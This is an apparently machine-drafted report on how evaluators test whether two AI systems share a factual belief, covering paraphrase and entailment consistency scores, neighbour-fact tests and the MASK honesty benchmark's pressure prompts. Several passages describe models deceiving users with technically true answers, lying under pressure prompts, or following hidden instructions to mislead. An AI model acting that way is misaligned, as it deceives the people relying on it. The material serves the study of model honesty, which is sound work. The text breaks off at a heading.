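# Testing whether AI systems share a factual belief

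## What it means for two systems to share a factual belief

Two AI systems share a factual belief when both take the same statement about the world to be true. Evaluators have practical reasons to ask whether models that give the same answer hold the same belief, and whether a model accepts what the company that built it accepts. They usually have only the systems' answers to go on. These are imperfect evidence, because systems can give the same answer for unrelated reasons, and systems that share a belief can give answers that look different. Work on the problem draws on philosophy, where philosophers have long disputed what a belief is, and on machine learning, where researchers can ask a system a question as often as they like and inspect the numbers it computes while answering.

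Suppose an evaluator asks two models for the usual temperature for baking a cake, and both reply "350°F". The first model connects this figure to other facts about baking. It uses the figure when a user wants a recipe, code for a smart oven or a rough maintenance budget for a bakery, and it can explain why a much hotter oven burns the crust before the middle sets. The second model's training data included many recipes with the phrase "bake at 350°F", and it repeats the phrase whenever a question looks like a recipe, but the figure has no effect on its other output. This example adapts one from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F and then looked for ways to tell genuine belief from "mere parroting".

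Both systems in the example are language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the *prompt*, and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. After "Bake the cake at", most of the probability might fall on 350 and a little on 325. A program then picks one continuation at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The result is a *sampled answer*, and running the same prompt again can produce a different one.

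### Claims, beliefs and credences

A *claim* is the true-or-false content of a statement, apart from its wording. "The usual setting for a cake is 350°F" and "the usual setting for a cake is about 177°C" express the same claim. In this report, a *belief* is a stable state of a system that tracks whether a claim is true and guides what the system says and does. The second model's 350°F doesn't guide the model broadly enough to count as a belief, because it affects only one kind of sentence. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1.

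Credences matter because a yes-or-no answer does not show how confident a system is. If systems A and B each answer "yes" whenever their credence in a claim c exceeds 0.5, credences of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same answer although they differ by 0.48, while credences of 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite answers although they differ by only 0.02. An evaluator who reports a shared belief should therefore state a tolerance ε and require |p<sub>A</sub>(c) − p<sub>B</sub>(c)| ≤ ε, where p<sub>A</sub>(c) and p<sub>B</sub>(c) are the two systems' credences in c. Both credences must also be high, since two systems with credences of 0.5 are equally uncertain about c and neither believes it.

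### Same answer, same belief, both correct, both honest

These four relations are easy to confuse. *Same answer* is a relation between two outputs, and an evaluator can check it by reading them. *Same belief* is a relation between the states that produced the outputs. The two cake models give the same answer without sharing a belief. Other models share a belief but give different answers, as when one replies "350°F" and another replies "a moderate oven".

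Two systems can share a belief without being correct. For example, two models trained on the same faulty cookbook may both believe its incorrect temperature of 450°F. Two systems are both honest if each states what it believes, whether or not their beliefs match. A model that believes the temperature is 450°F and says so is honest but mistaken. If it says 350°F, the correct temperature, only because the user seems to expect that figure, it is dishonest even though its answer is correct.

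A model can mislead a user without saying anything false. For example, it might believe that 450°F would ruin a cake but reply only that many bakers like a hot oven. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source models and found that some of them reliably deceive in this way. Marking a model's answers right or wrong therefore does not establish whether it is honest or what it believes.

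### What can stand for a developer's belief

When one of the two parties is a company, it has no single mind to examine, so evaluators use one of four stand-ins for its beliefs: answer labels, documentation, training records or the judgement of staff.

Answer labels are the answers that a developer has marked as correct in a training or test set. They are convenient, but a label can be wrong or can simplify a matter that the staff understand better. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) gives an example from a well-made dataset of scientific facts, which includes the sentence that humans have five senses, though this is not unambiguously true. When a model's answer matches a label, that doesn't show that anyone at the company believes the answer.

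Documentation has a different weakness, which is that it can carry information without knowing anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same is true of a dictionary, from which people learn about the world, and of tracks in the snow, from which they learn about wildlife. A help page on baking may also be out of date, or more cautious than its writers' own views.

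Training records show what a developer wanted a model to accept, which need not be what the developer believes. Slocum and colleagues wrote what they call "universe contexts", detailed descriptions of a world in which a false claim is true, and generated training documents from them. Treating those records as the team's opinions would wrongly attribute the 450°F claim to them. Staff judgement comes closest to belief in the ordinary sense, but colleagues disagree, and on most claims a company's staff have no common view. A finding that a model "agrees with its developer" is therefore unclear unless it specifies what was used to represent the developer's beliefs.

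### Two views of what makes a state a belief

On one view, *interpretationism*, a system has whatever beliefs best predict and explain its behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) illustrates this with people, who count as having beliefs because that hypothesis explains well what they do and what they would do in other circumstances. On this view, inner workings and conscious experience don't matter. Other circumstances are important in the baking case because the two models behave the same within a recipe but differently when someone asks for oven code.

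The strongest objection to interpretationism, which DeVita makes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that it ascribes mental states to artificial systems too readily. One can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it believes the room is cold, but few people want to say that it does. Interpretationists reply that the behaviour must be complex enough for beliefs to be the best explanation, which excludes the thermostat but leaves the threshold to judgement.

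Language models may also fail to meet the interpretationist's standard for having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires, because a slight change in a question can change the behaviour a good deal. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the shifting answers. If the first reply is right, a model may have no single belief for another model to share, and if the second is right, the evaluator cannot take the answers at face value.

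Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the entity that users talk to to the memory of a particular conversation. The evidence suggests a middle position between assigning beliefs to each conversation and assigning them to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested statistically whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's varied responses, and found that it predicts them well for highly capable models. Differences due to how a decision was framed largely disappeared in the strongest models. They also found that separate runs of one model on the same case diverge as each run reasons its way to a view, although evidence from one run usually still helps to predict another. An evaluator should therefore say whether "system" means a model in general or a model partway through a conversation.

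The other view is *representationalism*. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, believing a claim means having an internal representation that has the claim as its content and has the appropriate causal powers. In a language model, the natural candidates are patterns in the *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while processing text. Researchers look for these patterns with truth probes, small classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using only the activations.

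The main difficulty here is that a system can contain information that it does not believe. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* illustrates this with a forecaster who relies on an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing every tip, so the predictions depend entirely on what the uncle says but are the opposite of what he thinks, as his own purchases show. A probe could likewise extract information that a language model does not believe, such as "350°F is right" from the second cake model, whose oven code never uses the fact. Representationalists therefore require that the system itself use the representation, which makes behaviour part of the account again.

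Interpretationists and representationalists can still disagree about whether two models share a belief. The models might behave alike in every test but rely on different internal mechanisms. An interpretationist would count the belief as shared, while a representationalist would first want to know whether each model contains a state with that content and that role.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

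In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose criteria that an internal representation must meet before it is useful to call it a belief. They look inside models because they consider behavioural evidence too limited. Nobody can pay a language model for an accurate forecast, and the models they had in mind did little except produce text. The second reason has weakened, since evaluators now watch models use tools and complete practical tasks. The criteria remain useful, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

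*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. A representation that marked "Paris is in France" and most comparable sentences as false would not help explain why the model performs well. The test set must contain only settled questions, so it cannot include whether humans have free will.

*Coherence* requires beliefs to fit together in logic and meaning. If a method finds that a model accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should also find that the model accepts "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should still work on sentences that join either of these to another with "and".

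*Uniformity* requires that one method of decoding work across subjects. A pattern that separates true from false statements about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities is not uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, because a set of separate codes might track truth accurately and still be of little help to anyone trying to decode them.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Their example is a prompt about leaving the house in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher locates the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shifts it towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief.

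If a system's states count as beliefs only when they are mostly right about settled matters, then any two systems with beliefs will, by definition, agree on most settled matters. The temperature for baking a cake is a settled matter, so two models' agreement on it is little evidence that they are especially similar.

### Whether next-word prediction leaves room for belief

Some writers think the search for beliefs in language models is misguided. Emily Bender and colleagues gave this view its best-known label in 2021, when they described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against using "knows" and "believes" casually, because all a bare model does, "at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

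Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still have beliefs about the companies she buys. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict the next word, particularly in a physics textbook. The reply shows that such a system could have beliefs, but not that any model does, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as a largely empirical question.

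Hofweber and colleagues give a version of the worry that this reply does not answer. They grant that a model may build an accurate picture of the world as a means of prediction. But they argue that a belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining something false is no defect. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state is defective only if it predicts text badly, so it is not a belief even when it is true. They think later training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for, and some of those states can then become beliefs. The systems that most people use have had such training, but raters also reward pleasant or concise answers, so truth is at best one standard among several.

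The dispute remains open. Shanahan has since denied that he is a reductionist. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he ties belief to behaviour and finds the word more apt as the system around the model grows richer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in these systems. By contrast, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest position that a model, much like an animal, can have mental states that are not equivalent to human ones. Shared belief can be tested without settling this dispute, because the tests only need a state that is stable, tracks truth and guides output. Readers who doubt that such a state is a belief can use Chalmers's term, *quasi-belief*.

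### From "same answer" to "same belief"

None of these papers states the full inference from matching answers to a shared belief. The five premises below are a reconstruction of what it needs, each with a way it can fail.

1. *The answers are stable under rewording.* To "What temperature do I bake a cake at?" both models reply 350°F. To "My sponge is ready, where do I set the dial?" the first model repeats the figure and the second replies 425°F. The match belonged to one form of words.

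2. *The answers express what each system relies on.* A supermarket's hidden instructions tell one model to follow the company's recipe card, which gives 350°F. The model complies when customers ask. When it writes the program for an oven, it sets 400°F.

3. *Both systems understand the same claim.* One model takes the question to be about a conventional oven and the other takes it to be about a fan oven, which cooks faster at the same setting. Both say 350°F, and they would disagree about either oven if the question named it.

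4. *Background beliefs neither produce nor hide the match.* One model believes that cakes need 325°F and also that the user's oven runs 25 degrees cool, so it recommends a setting of 350°F. The other believes that cakes need 350°F and that the oven is accurate. Two disagreements have cancelled out.

5. *The match is not an artefact of the test format.* A multiple-choice question offers 35°F, 350°F and 3,500°F. Any system that avoids absurd options will choose the middle one, including a system with no view on whether 350°F is better than 400°F.

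The fourth premise follows from the interpretationist account of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires "in a world in which P (together with one's other beliefs) were true". A system's answer therefore depends on its desires and other beliefs as well as on whether it believes P, so a single answer cannot isolate one belief.

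In practice, the premises also interfere with one another, because rewording a question can change which beliefs affect the answer. For example, "Where do I set the dial?" involves beliefs about the user's oven that "What temperature does a cake need?" does not. If a model's answer changes between the two, an evaluator who varies only the wording cannot tell whether the model's view of cakes is unstable or whether it has a stable view of cakes and a separate view about the oven.

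If a premise in the argument that two systems share a belief turns out to be false, the argument fails, but the systems may still share the belief. Inferring different beliefs from different answers can go wrong in the same ways. Asked what temperature to bake a cake at, one model might answer 325°F because it assumes a fan oven, and another 350°F because it assumes a conventional one. The two may still agree completely about how a cake bakes in each kind of oven.

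## Consistency tests: rewording, negation and implication

Inferring "same belief" from "same answer" first assumes that each system's answer stays the same when the wording changes. Evaluators check this with consistency tests, which compare a system's answers to questions linked by meaning or logic. Some tests only reword a question. Others ask about the claim's denial, its consequences or related facts, and so give evidence about the belief as well as the effect of wording. Most need no answer key, because the evaluator compares the answers only with one another. A model that wrongly accepts 450°F as the oven temperature for a cake can therefore be as consistent as one that accepts 350°F.

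### The tests and their formulas

Let f(q) stand for a model's answer to question q. *Paraphrase consistency* is the share of pairs of equivalent questions that the model answers alike:

PC = (number of pairs with f(q<sub>i</sub>) = f(q<sub>j</sub>)) ÷ (number of pairs)

Suppose an evaluator words the baking question in four ways, and the model answers 350°F to three and 425°F to the fourth. Three of the six possible pairs of answers match, so the score is 50%, even though three-quarters of the answers are the same.

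Random sampling also lowers the score. Suppose a model replies 350°F with probability 0.8 and 325°F with probability 0.2, whatever the wording. Two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so an evaluator who collects one answer per wording will measure a consistency of about 68%, even though the wording has no effect. To avoid attributing this inconsistency to the wording, the evaluator can repeat a single wording many times and use the match rate as a baseline, or take f(q) to be the most common answer over many runs.

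*Negation consistency* is the share of claims for which the model accepts exactly one of the claim and its denial. If c is "cakes usually bake at 350°F" and f gives "true" or "false", the score is:

NC = (number of claims with f(c) ≠ f(not-c)) ÷ (number of claims)

This test detects a model that replies "true" to everything. Such a model would have perfect paraphrase consistency but a negation score of zero. The denial must be the exact negation of c. "Cakes usually bake at 450°F" is incompatible with c but is not its negation, because both could be false, so a model may consistently reject both.

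A related test reverses a relation. A model that places event A before event B should place B after A. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) traced some failures on such questions to a bias towards one relation, such as answering "before" more often than "after". It traced others to reasoning errors, such as working out the relation of B to A and then reporting it as the relation of A to B. Errors of this second kind are weak evidence about whether the model has a stable view of the dates.

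*Entailment consistency* concerns what follows from a claim. If the usual setting for a cake is 350°F (c), then the usual setting is above 300°F (d). Over a set of such pairs, with N counting the pairs that received the stated answers:

EC = N(c true, d true) ÷ N(c true)

*Contrapositive consistency* runs the same rule backwards. If d is false, c must be false too:

CC = N(c false, d false) ÷ N(d false)

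Accepting c while rejecting d is the only combination that violates either rule. The two scores can still differ widely because they have different denominators.

Evaluators can also ask about *neighbouring facts*, which someone who held the belief would probably know but which do not follow logically from it. For the 350°F claim, one neighbour is that a much hotter oven burns the crust before the middle sets. The usual score combines the share of correct answers on the target question with an average over its neighbours.

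All these tests need control questions whose answers ought to differ. The cake model that repeats "bake at 350°F" whenever a question looks like a recipe will pass any number of rewordings, but it will also give that answer when asked how hot an oven should be for pizza. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (2025) formally requires that answers stay the same when only the phrasing changes and shift when the user's purpose changes. Its method generates rewordings by translating a prompt through a series of dissimilar languages and back into English. It then separates the variation in a model's answers into parts due to purpose and phrasing, and attributes the remainder to the model's uncertainty.

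### Early results

Elazar and colleagues established this kind of test in 2021 with ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that express the same relation in different words. For a company's headquarters, one sentence might read "X is based in ___" and another "The headquarters of X is in ___". English models of the time often gave different answers when the wording changed. A year later, Fierro and Søgaard extended the method to dozens of other languages with mParaRel and found multilingual models even less consistent in those languages than in English.

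In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues adopted the ParaRel score and added tests of implication. They trained small models, of about 100 million parameters, to answer questions or mark statements true or false. On one dataset, the models gave the same answer to both wordings in 69.5% of paraphrase pairs, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" On another, the figure was only 25.8%.

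The lower figure may understate consistency. The prompts in that dataset were database fragments, such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", which Hase and colleagues reworded by changing the form of the name and substituting a synonym for the relation. Mary Good received several awards, so the dataset lists more than one correct completion. A model that named a different real award each time would be scored as inconsistent even though it hadn't contradicted itself.

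One test of implication used pairs such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain". When a model classified the premise correctly, it also classified the implied claim correctly 85.6% of the time. But when it got the implied claim wrong, it rejected the premise only 16.5% of the time. In the remaining cases its answers were inconsistent, such as accepting that a viper is a vertebrate but denying that it has a brain.

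An invented example with 120 pairs shows how both figures can hold for one model. The model accepts c in 100 pairs, and of these it accepts d in 86 and rejects it in 14. It rejects c in the other 20, and of these it rejects d in 3. Entailment consistency is 86%. The model rejects d in 17 pairs and rejects c in only 3 of them, so contrapositive consistency is about 18%. The forbidden combination occurs in only 14 of the 120 pairs. A contrapositive score of 16.5% therefore means that the model seldom rejects the premise in the minority of cases where it rejects the consequence, not that it breaks the rule five times out of six. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting the count of forbidden combinations along with the two rates.

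On the dataset with the 69.5% average, paraphrase consistency was 91.8% when the model answered the main question correctly and 61.4% when it answered incorrectly. This gap may be partly because training text states well-known facts in many wordings. If so, high consistency on such facts is weaker evidence of a belief than the same score on an obscure or mistaken claim.

Hase and colleagues then adjusted a model's weights to reverse one answer and recorded which other answers changed. The connections between answers looked essentially random to them. When reversing answer A changed B, and reversing B changed C, reversing A also changed C 67% of the time on one dataset and 24% on another. A logically consistent model should reach 100%. This test is more demanding than a questionnaire because a model's answers might fit together even if none of them depends on any other.

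These models were tiny by current standards, but larger ones still had the problem. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) compared answers across four prompts and found no model perfectly consistent. Small changes in wording could turn agreement into disagreement, particularly on controversial claims and common misconceptions. Zephyr-7b-alpha, a small open model, had very few inconsistencies and the most stable view overall, ahead of GPT-4. GPT-4 did worse partly because its careful, indirect replies were hard to read as a yes or a no. An evaluator has to decide in advance how to score such replies. Counting them as a separate answer makes a cautious model look unstable, and dropping them leaves a score based only on the questions the model answered directly.

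### Neighbouring facts and consistent mistakes

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked and still change it when contradicted. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that one model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For instance, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when told that other agents favoured him.

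Xu and colleagues propose that a robust belief comes with knowledge of the surrounding facts, and that an isolated, memorised fact does not. Their score for a fact with m neighbours is:

NCB = p̂(target) × (p̂<sub>1</sub> × p̂<sub>2</sub> × … × p̂<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1/m</sup>

Each p̂ is the share of sampled answers that are correct, and NCB stands for "neighbor-consistency belief". If a model always gives 350°F for a cake, and gets three neighbouring questions right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.71. Because the score multiplies the neighbours' shares, a model that never answers one neighbouring question correctly scores zero.

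They assembled 2,000 facts that do not change over time, drawn equally from natural science, arts and culture, social science and sport, with about eight neighbours each. For each of four models, they kept only the facts it had answered correctly every time and ranked them by NCB. They then showed the model misleading material, such as wrong answers from other agents. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, accuracy fell by 28.8% on the lowest-ranked 35% of facts and by 17.6% on the highest-ranked 35%. The difference was about ten percentage points for every model. Checking neighbouring facts therefore provides information that repeating the question does not, but only a moderate amount, since models also kept most of their low-ranked answers.

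NCB counts correct answers rather than coherent ones, which limits its use for finding shared beliefs. A model that firmly accepts that a cake should be baked at 450°F, and everything that would follow from that, scores zero. To detect such a belief, an evaluator would need an answer key written as if the false claim were true. The "universe contexts" that Slocum and colleagues wrote for their training documents could supply one.

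Mistakes are also useful because a model's consistency on them is harder to attribute to the truth being common in its training data. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) studied whether GPT-4o makes the same mistakes across different prompts. It did when they changed the phrasing or even the language, but its answers were often inconsistent when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information. They conclude that the model's answers may not reflect a single universal picture of the world.

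In the baking case, such a model would give 375°F for a cake in ten English wordings and in French, but assume 350°F when calculating a bakery's energy use. It would pass every ordinary paraphrase test. The finding suggests that the state that survives rewording may be tied to one type of question, and that evaluators learn more from changing the task than from adding paraphrases.

### How the form of the question changes the test

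The questions "Is it true that cakes bake at 350°F?", "Do you believe that cakes bake at 350°F?" and "I believe that cakes bake at 350°F. Do you agree?" test different things. The first is only about cakes. The answer to the second also depends on how the developer trained the model to describe itself, so a model may answer yes to the first and then reply to the second that, as an AI, it has no beliefs. The third is a mild pressure prompt, because the user's stated belief gives the model a reason to agree. An evaluator who pools all three into one paraphrase score will mistake these differences for an unstable belief about cakes.

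Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested a further form of question, "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes even when p is false, because the question is about the user's belief. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the published study, which put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that…"), they were only 1.6% less likely to acknowledge a false belief.

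The choice of verb also makes a large difference. Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten open-weight models on the same 1,000 statements, half of them false, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones. This gap rose to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed with "seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements. Among the five largest models, accuracy on false statements was at least 73% when the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident, but dropped sharply at 100%.

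Nguyen and Salim attribute the failures to confusion about the task, in which the model checks whether p is true when the question is whether the user believes it. The models' written reasoning fits this account. Where it consisted mainly of fact-checking, accuracy on false statements was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% otherwise. Because that correlation could have another cause, they also varied the instructions. For ordinary belief verbs, accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they told the models not to fact-check, and fell to 37.2% when they required fact-checking. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, an earlier version of the study with nine models, reported a rise from 51% to 88%. Neither version establishes how closed frontier models behave, but the effect of the instructions shows that the open models were able to identify what the user believes and were answering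 the wrong question.

All these experiments test whether a model keeps track of a user's belief, so a failure does not mean that the model's own view is unstable. A failure may even reveal that view. If a user says "I believe cakes bake at 600°F. Do I believe that?" and the model answers no, the most likely explanation is that the model rejects the claim about cakes.

Research on *Moore's paradox* bears on how "is p true?" relates to "do you believe p?". The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) built sentences of this kind from 200 statements and asked 12 models whether each made sense when a character sincerely said it. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less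 often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do.

The judgement held under rewording and changed when the context warranted it. When Robin was only reading the statement aloud from a worksheet before adding that she did not believe it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 points for models that did not. The classroom setting had far less effect on comparison sentences.

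Zheng and colleagues then examined whether the models reach this judgement by reasoning about what Robin believes. They asked each model what Robin would say in various states of mind and, separately, what state of mind she might be in when she says the paradoxical sentence. The answers often did not match. Most models said Robin might say the sentence in states of mind where, by their own earlier ratings, she never would, and reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. Some models named Moore in their written reasoning in more than 89% of cases, which suggests they were recalling a known rule about such sentences.

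Although the models in this study judged another speaker's words rather than reporting their own beliefs, the result gives evaluators a reason for caution. A model that has learned the rule might answer "yes" both to "Is it true?" and to "Do you believe it?" because answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other would sound absurd. Agreement between the two answers would then add little to the evidence from either one.

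### Why passing is neither sufficient nor necessary

A program could consist of nothing but a table that pairs a thousand wordings of the baking question with the answer "350°F". It would be perfectly consistent across those wordings without having any belief about cakes. If its author knew the questions in advance, adding rows for negations, implications and neighbouring facts would let it pass those tests too. Ned Block made the general point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation entirely by looking up stored replies.

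Training can make a language model behave more like a lookup table. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that a model did not know and trained it on paraphrases of each one. The model then answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, but its average accuracy was only 30.9% when it was given misleading context. When they instead trained the model to give the same answer whatever text came before the question, its accuracy was 93.0% without misleading context and 60.6% with it. The 60.6% does not prove that the model had acquired a belief, because the method trained it specifically to resist surrounding text.

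An evaluator can respond to the lookup-table objection by asking questions that nobody could have listed beforehand. Suppose the right setting depends on 20 yes-or-no details, such as whether the oven has a fan, whether the tin is dark and whether the kitchen is at high altitude. These details can combine in more than a million (2<sup>20</sup>) ways. A system that handles fresh combinations correctly is unlikely to have a stored row for each, and the better explanation is that it reuses a smaller number of states. Correct answers therefore make a table implausible without ruling one out, but only if the evaluator has kept the test questions out of the training data.

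Passing these tests is also not strictly necessary for having a belief, since people have beliefs and fail the tests too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in everyday reasoning problems could make both people and language models more or less accurate. Inattention or guessing could not fully explain the human errors, because participants who saw a problem again tended to repeat their mistake. If having a belief required a perfect score, most people would have few beliefs. Implication tests are particularly strict. For example, a baker may be sure that a cake bakes at 350°F but have no idea what that is in Celsius.

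A graded result can still change how likely a belief is, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The odds that a system has the belief, after an answer, equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

P(answer | belief) ÷ P(answer | no belief)

Suppose a system with the 350°F belief answers a question about oven code correctly 90% of the time, while a system that only repeats the phrase does so 30% of the time. A correct answer then triples the odds that a system has the belief rather than only repeating the phrase. Correct answers to four such independent questions multiply those odds by 3<sup>4</sup> = 81. On a simple rewording, both systems might succeed 90% of the time, in which case even a hundred correct answers would leave the odds unchanged.

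The same calculation covers failures. The chance of a wrong answer on the code question is 10% if the system has the belief and 70% if it doesn't, so a wrong answer divides the odds of belief by seven. Three correct answers and one wrong one still multiply the odds by 27/7, or almost four. A single failure is therefore compatible with a belief, as it should be if human believers fail occasionally.

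The percentages in this example are invented. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them from systems whose beliefs they already have reason to trust or doubt. It is also hard to make the questions independent. If one sentence in a popular cookbook answers all four, they provide little more evidence than a single question. Paraphrase consistency is therefore best used as a minimum requirement, as in the MASK honesty benchmark, which checks for consistent answers before attributing a belief to a model. Most of the positive evidence has to come from implied and neighbouring questions.

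### Comparing the answer patterns of two systems

To test whether two systems share a belief, an evaluator can write one family of questions, put every question to both and compare the full set of answers. The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the answers match. In this invented example, the last question is a control:

| Question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| What temperature do I bake a cake at? | 350°F | 350°F |
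| My sponge is ready. Where do I set the dial? | 350°F | 350°F |
| True or false: cakes do not usually bake at 350°F. | False | False |
| Is the usual setting for a cake above 300°F? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the usual setting for a cake in Celsius? | 177°C | 200°C |
| Would a cake bake properly at 450°F? | No | Yes |
| What preheat value should my smart-oven code use for a cake? | 350°F | 425°F |
| What temperature do I bake a pizza at? | 475°F | 350°F |

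The systems agree on only the first four of the seven questions about cakes, so an evaluator who stopped there would report complete agreement. System A's answers are consistent with each other. System B gives 350°F when a question resembles a recipe, including a recipe for pizza, but not when it has to convert the figure or use it in code. Some other belief, such as a mistaken rule for converting to Celsius, might explain any one of its odd answers, but no single mistake of that kind explains all of them. A simpler explanation is that System B repeats the phrase without holding the belief.

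The evaluator has to compare the systems' individual answers, not just their overall scores. Suppose two systems each give the expected answer to eight out of ten yes-or-no questions. They agree on all ten if they miss the same two questions, but on only six if they have no missed questions in common.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) found that two AI systems could pass the same validity check while representing situations differently. Language models turned descriptions of games and open-ended situations into runnable formal models, made up of states and the transitions between them. On the open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed the basic validity check in all 27 cases. Among the valid formal models compared, 10 of Claude's 11 included an element of chance, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 did.

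The same study shows why an evaluator should run each system more than once. The formal models varied between runs even with identical prompts and the sampling temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. Only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference answer in all three attempts. If Systems A and B each agree with their own earlier answers on 90% of questions, 88% agreement between them does not suggest a difference, but agreement on four out of seven, as in the baking table, would.

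Models sometimes give unexpected answers because the question is ambiguous. When all five language models in the study departed from the reference on the same game, the likely cause was that its description had several reasonable interpretations. If both cake models gave an unexpected answer to "Would a cake bake properly at 450°F?", the evaluator should first check whether "cake" could include something small that bakes well at that temperature.

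## Pressure and cross-questioning

Two systems can give matching answers to a set of linked questions without either being sincere, for instance if hidden instructions tell both to answer from the same text. Evaluators mainly look for evidence of sincerity by giving a model a reason to misstate its view and seeing whether its answer changes, or by questioning it further about an answer it has already given.

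### Comparing neutral and pressured answers

The first method needs two kinds of prompt. A *neutral question* gives a model no reason to answer other than as it believes. A *pressure prompt* gives it a reason to state something it does not believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, combined the two in a test of honesty that works in five steps:

1. *Proposition.* Each test item has a claim with one open value. The value can be a yes or no (whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%) or a number (what the rate was). The researchers also record the correct value, here 11.4%.

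2. *Pressure prompt.* A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide.

3. *Neutral questions.* In separate conversations without that goal, the evaluator puts one direct question about the claim to the model three times. For yes-or-no claims, the evaluator adds two indirect questions about related details.

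4. *Judging.* Another language model, the judge, reads each answer and records which value of the proposition it commits the model to. A phrase such as "some people say" commits it to none. A program then compares the recorded values, because judges proved unreliable when they had to decide directly whether two answers agreed.

5. *Verdict.* If the neutral answers conflict, or the model does not know, the verdict is "no belief", and the model cannot have lied. Otherwise the pressured answer is a lie if its value differs from the neutral one, honest if the values match, and evasive if it commits to no value.

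If a model answers 350°F in every neutral conversation but recommends 450°F in a brochure for an oven maker that wants to advertise fast baking, then under these rules it has lied. If its neutral answers were 350°F, 350°F and 325°F, the verdict would be "no belief", whatever the brochure contained.

A model that answers yes or no at random has a 25% chance of passing the belief check's three direct questions, which requires giving the same answer each time (0.5³ + 0.5³). If it also guesses on the two indirect questions, its chance of passing falls to about 6%. A model that gives its preferred answer 90% of the time passes the three direct questions only 73% of the time, so the check also discards some fairly stable views. Numerical claims have no indirect questions, so a model that only repeats "350°F" in recipes would pass as having a belief.

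In some items, hidden instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues ask no neutral questions for these items, because they assume that the model believes what the instructions state. Any two systems that read the same instructions would "share" these beliefs, so an evaluator who compares systems should leave these items out. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026), a preview of an independent replication, reports that 274 of the 1,000 public items are of this kind.

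### Lying rates in 2025 and since

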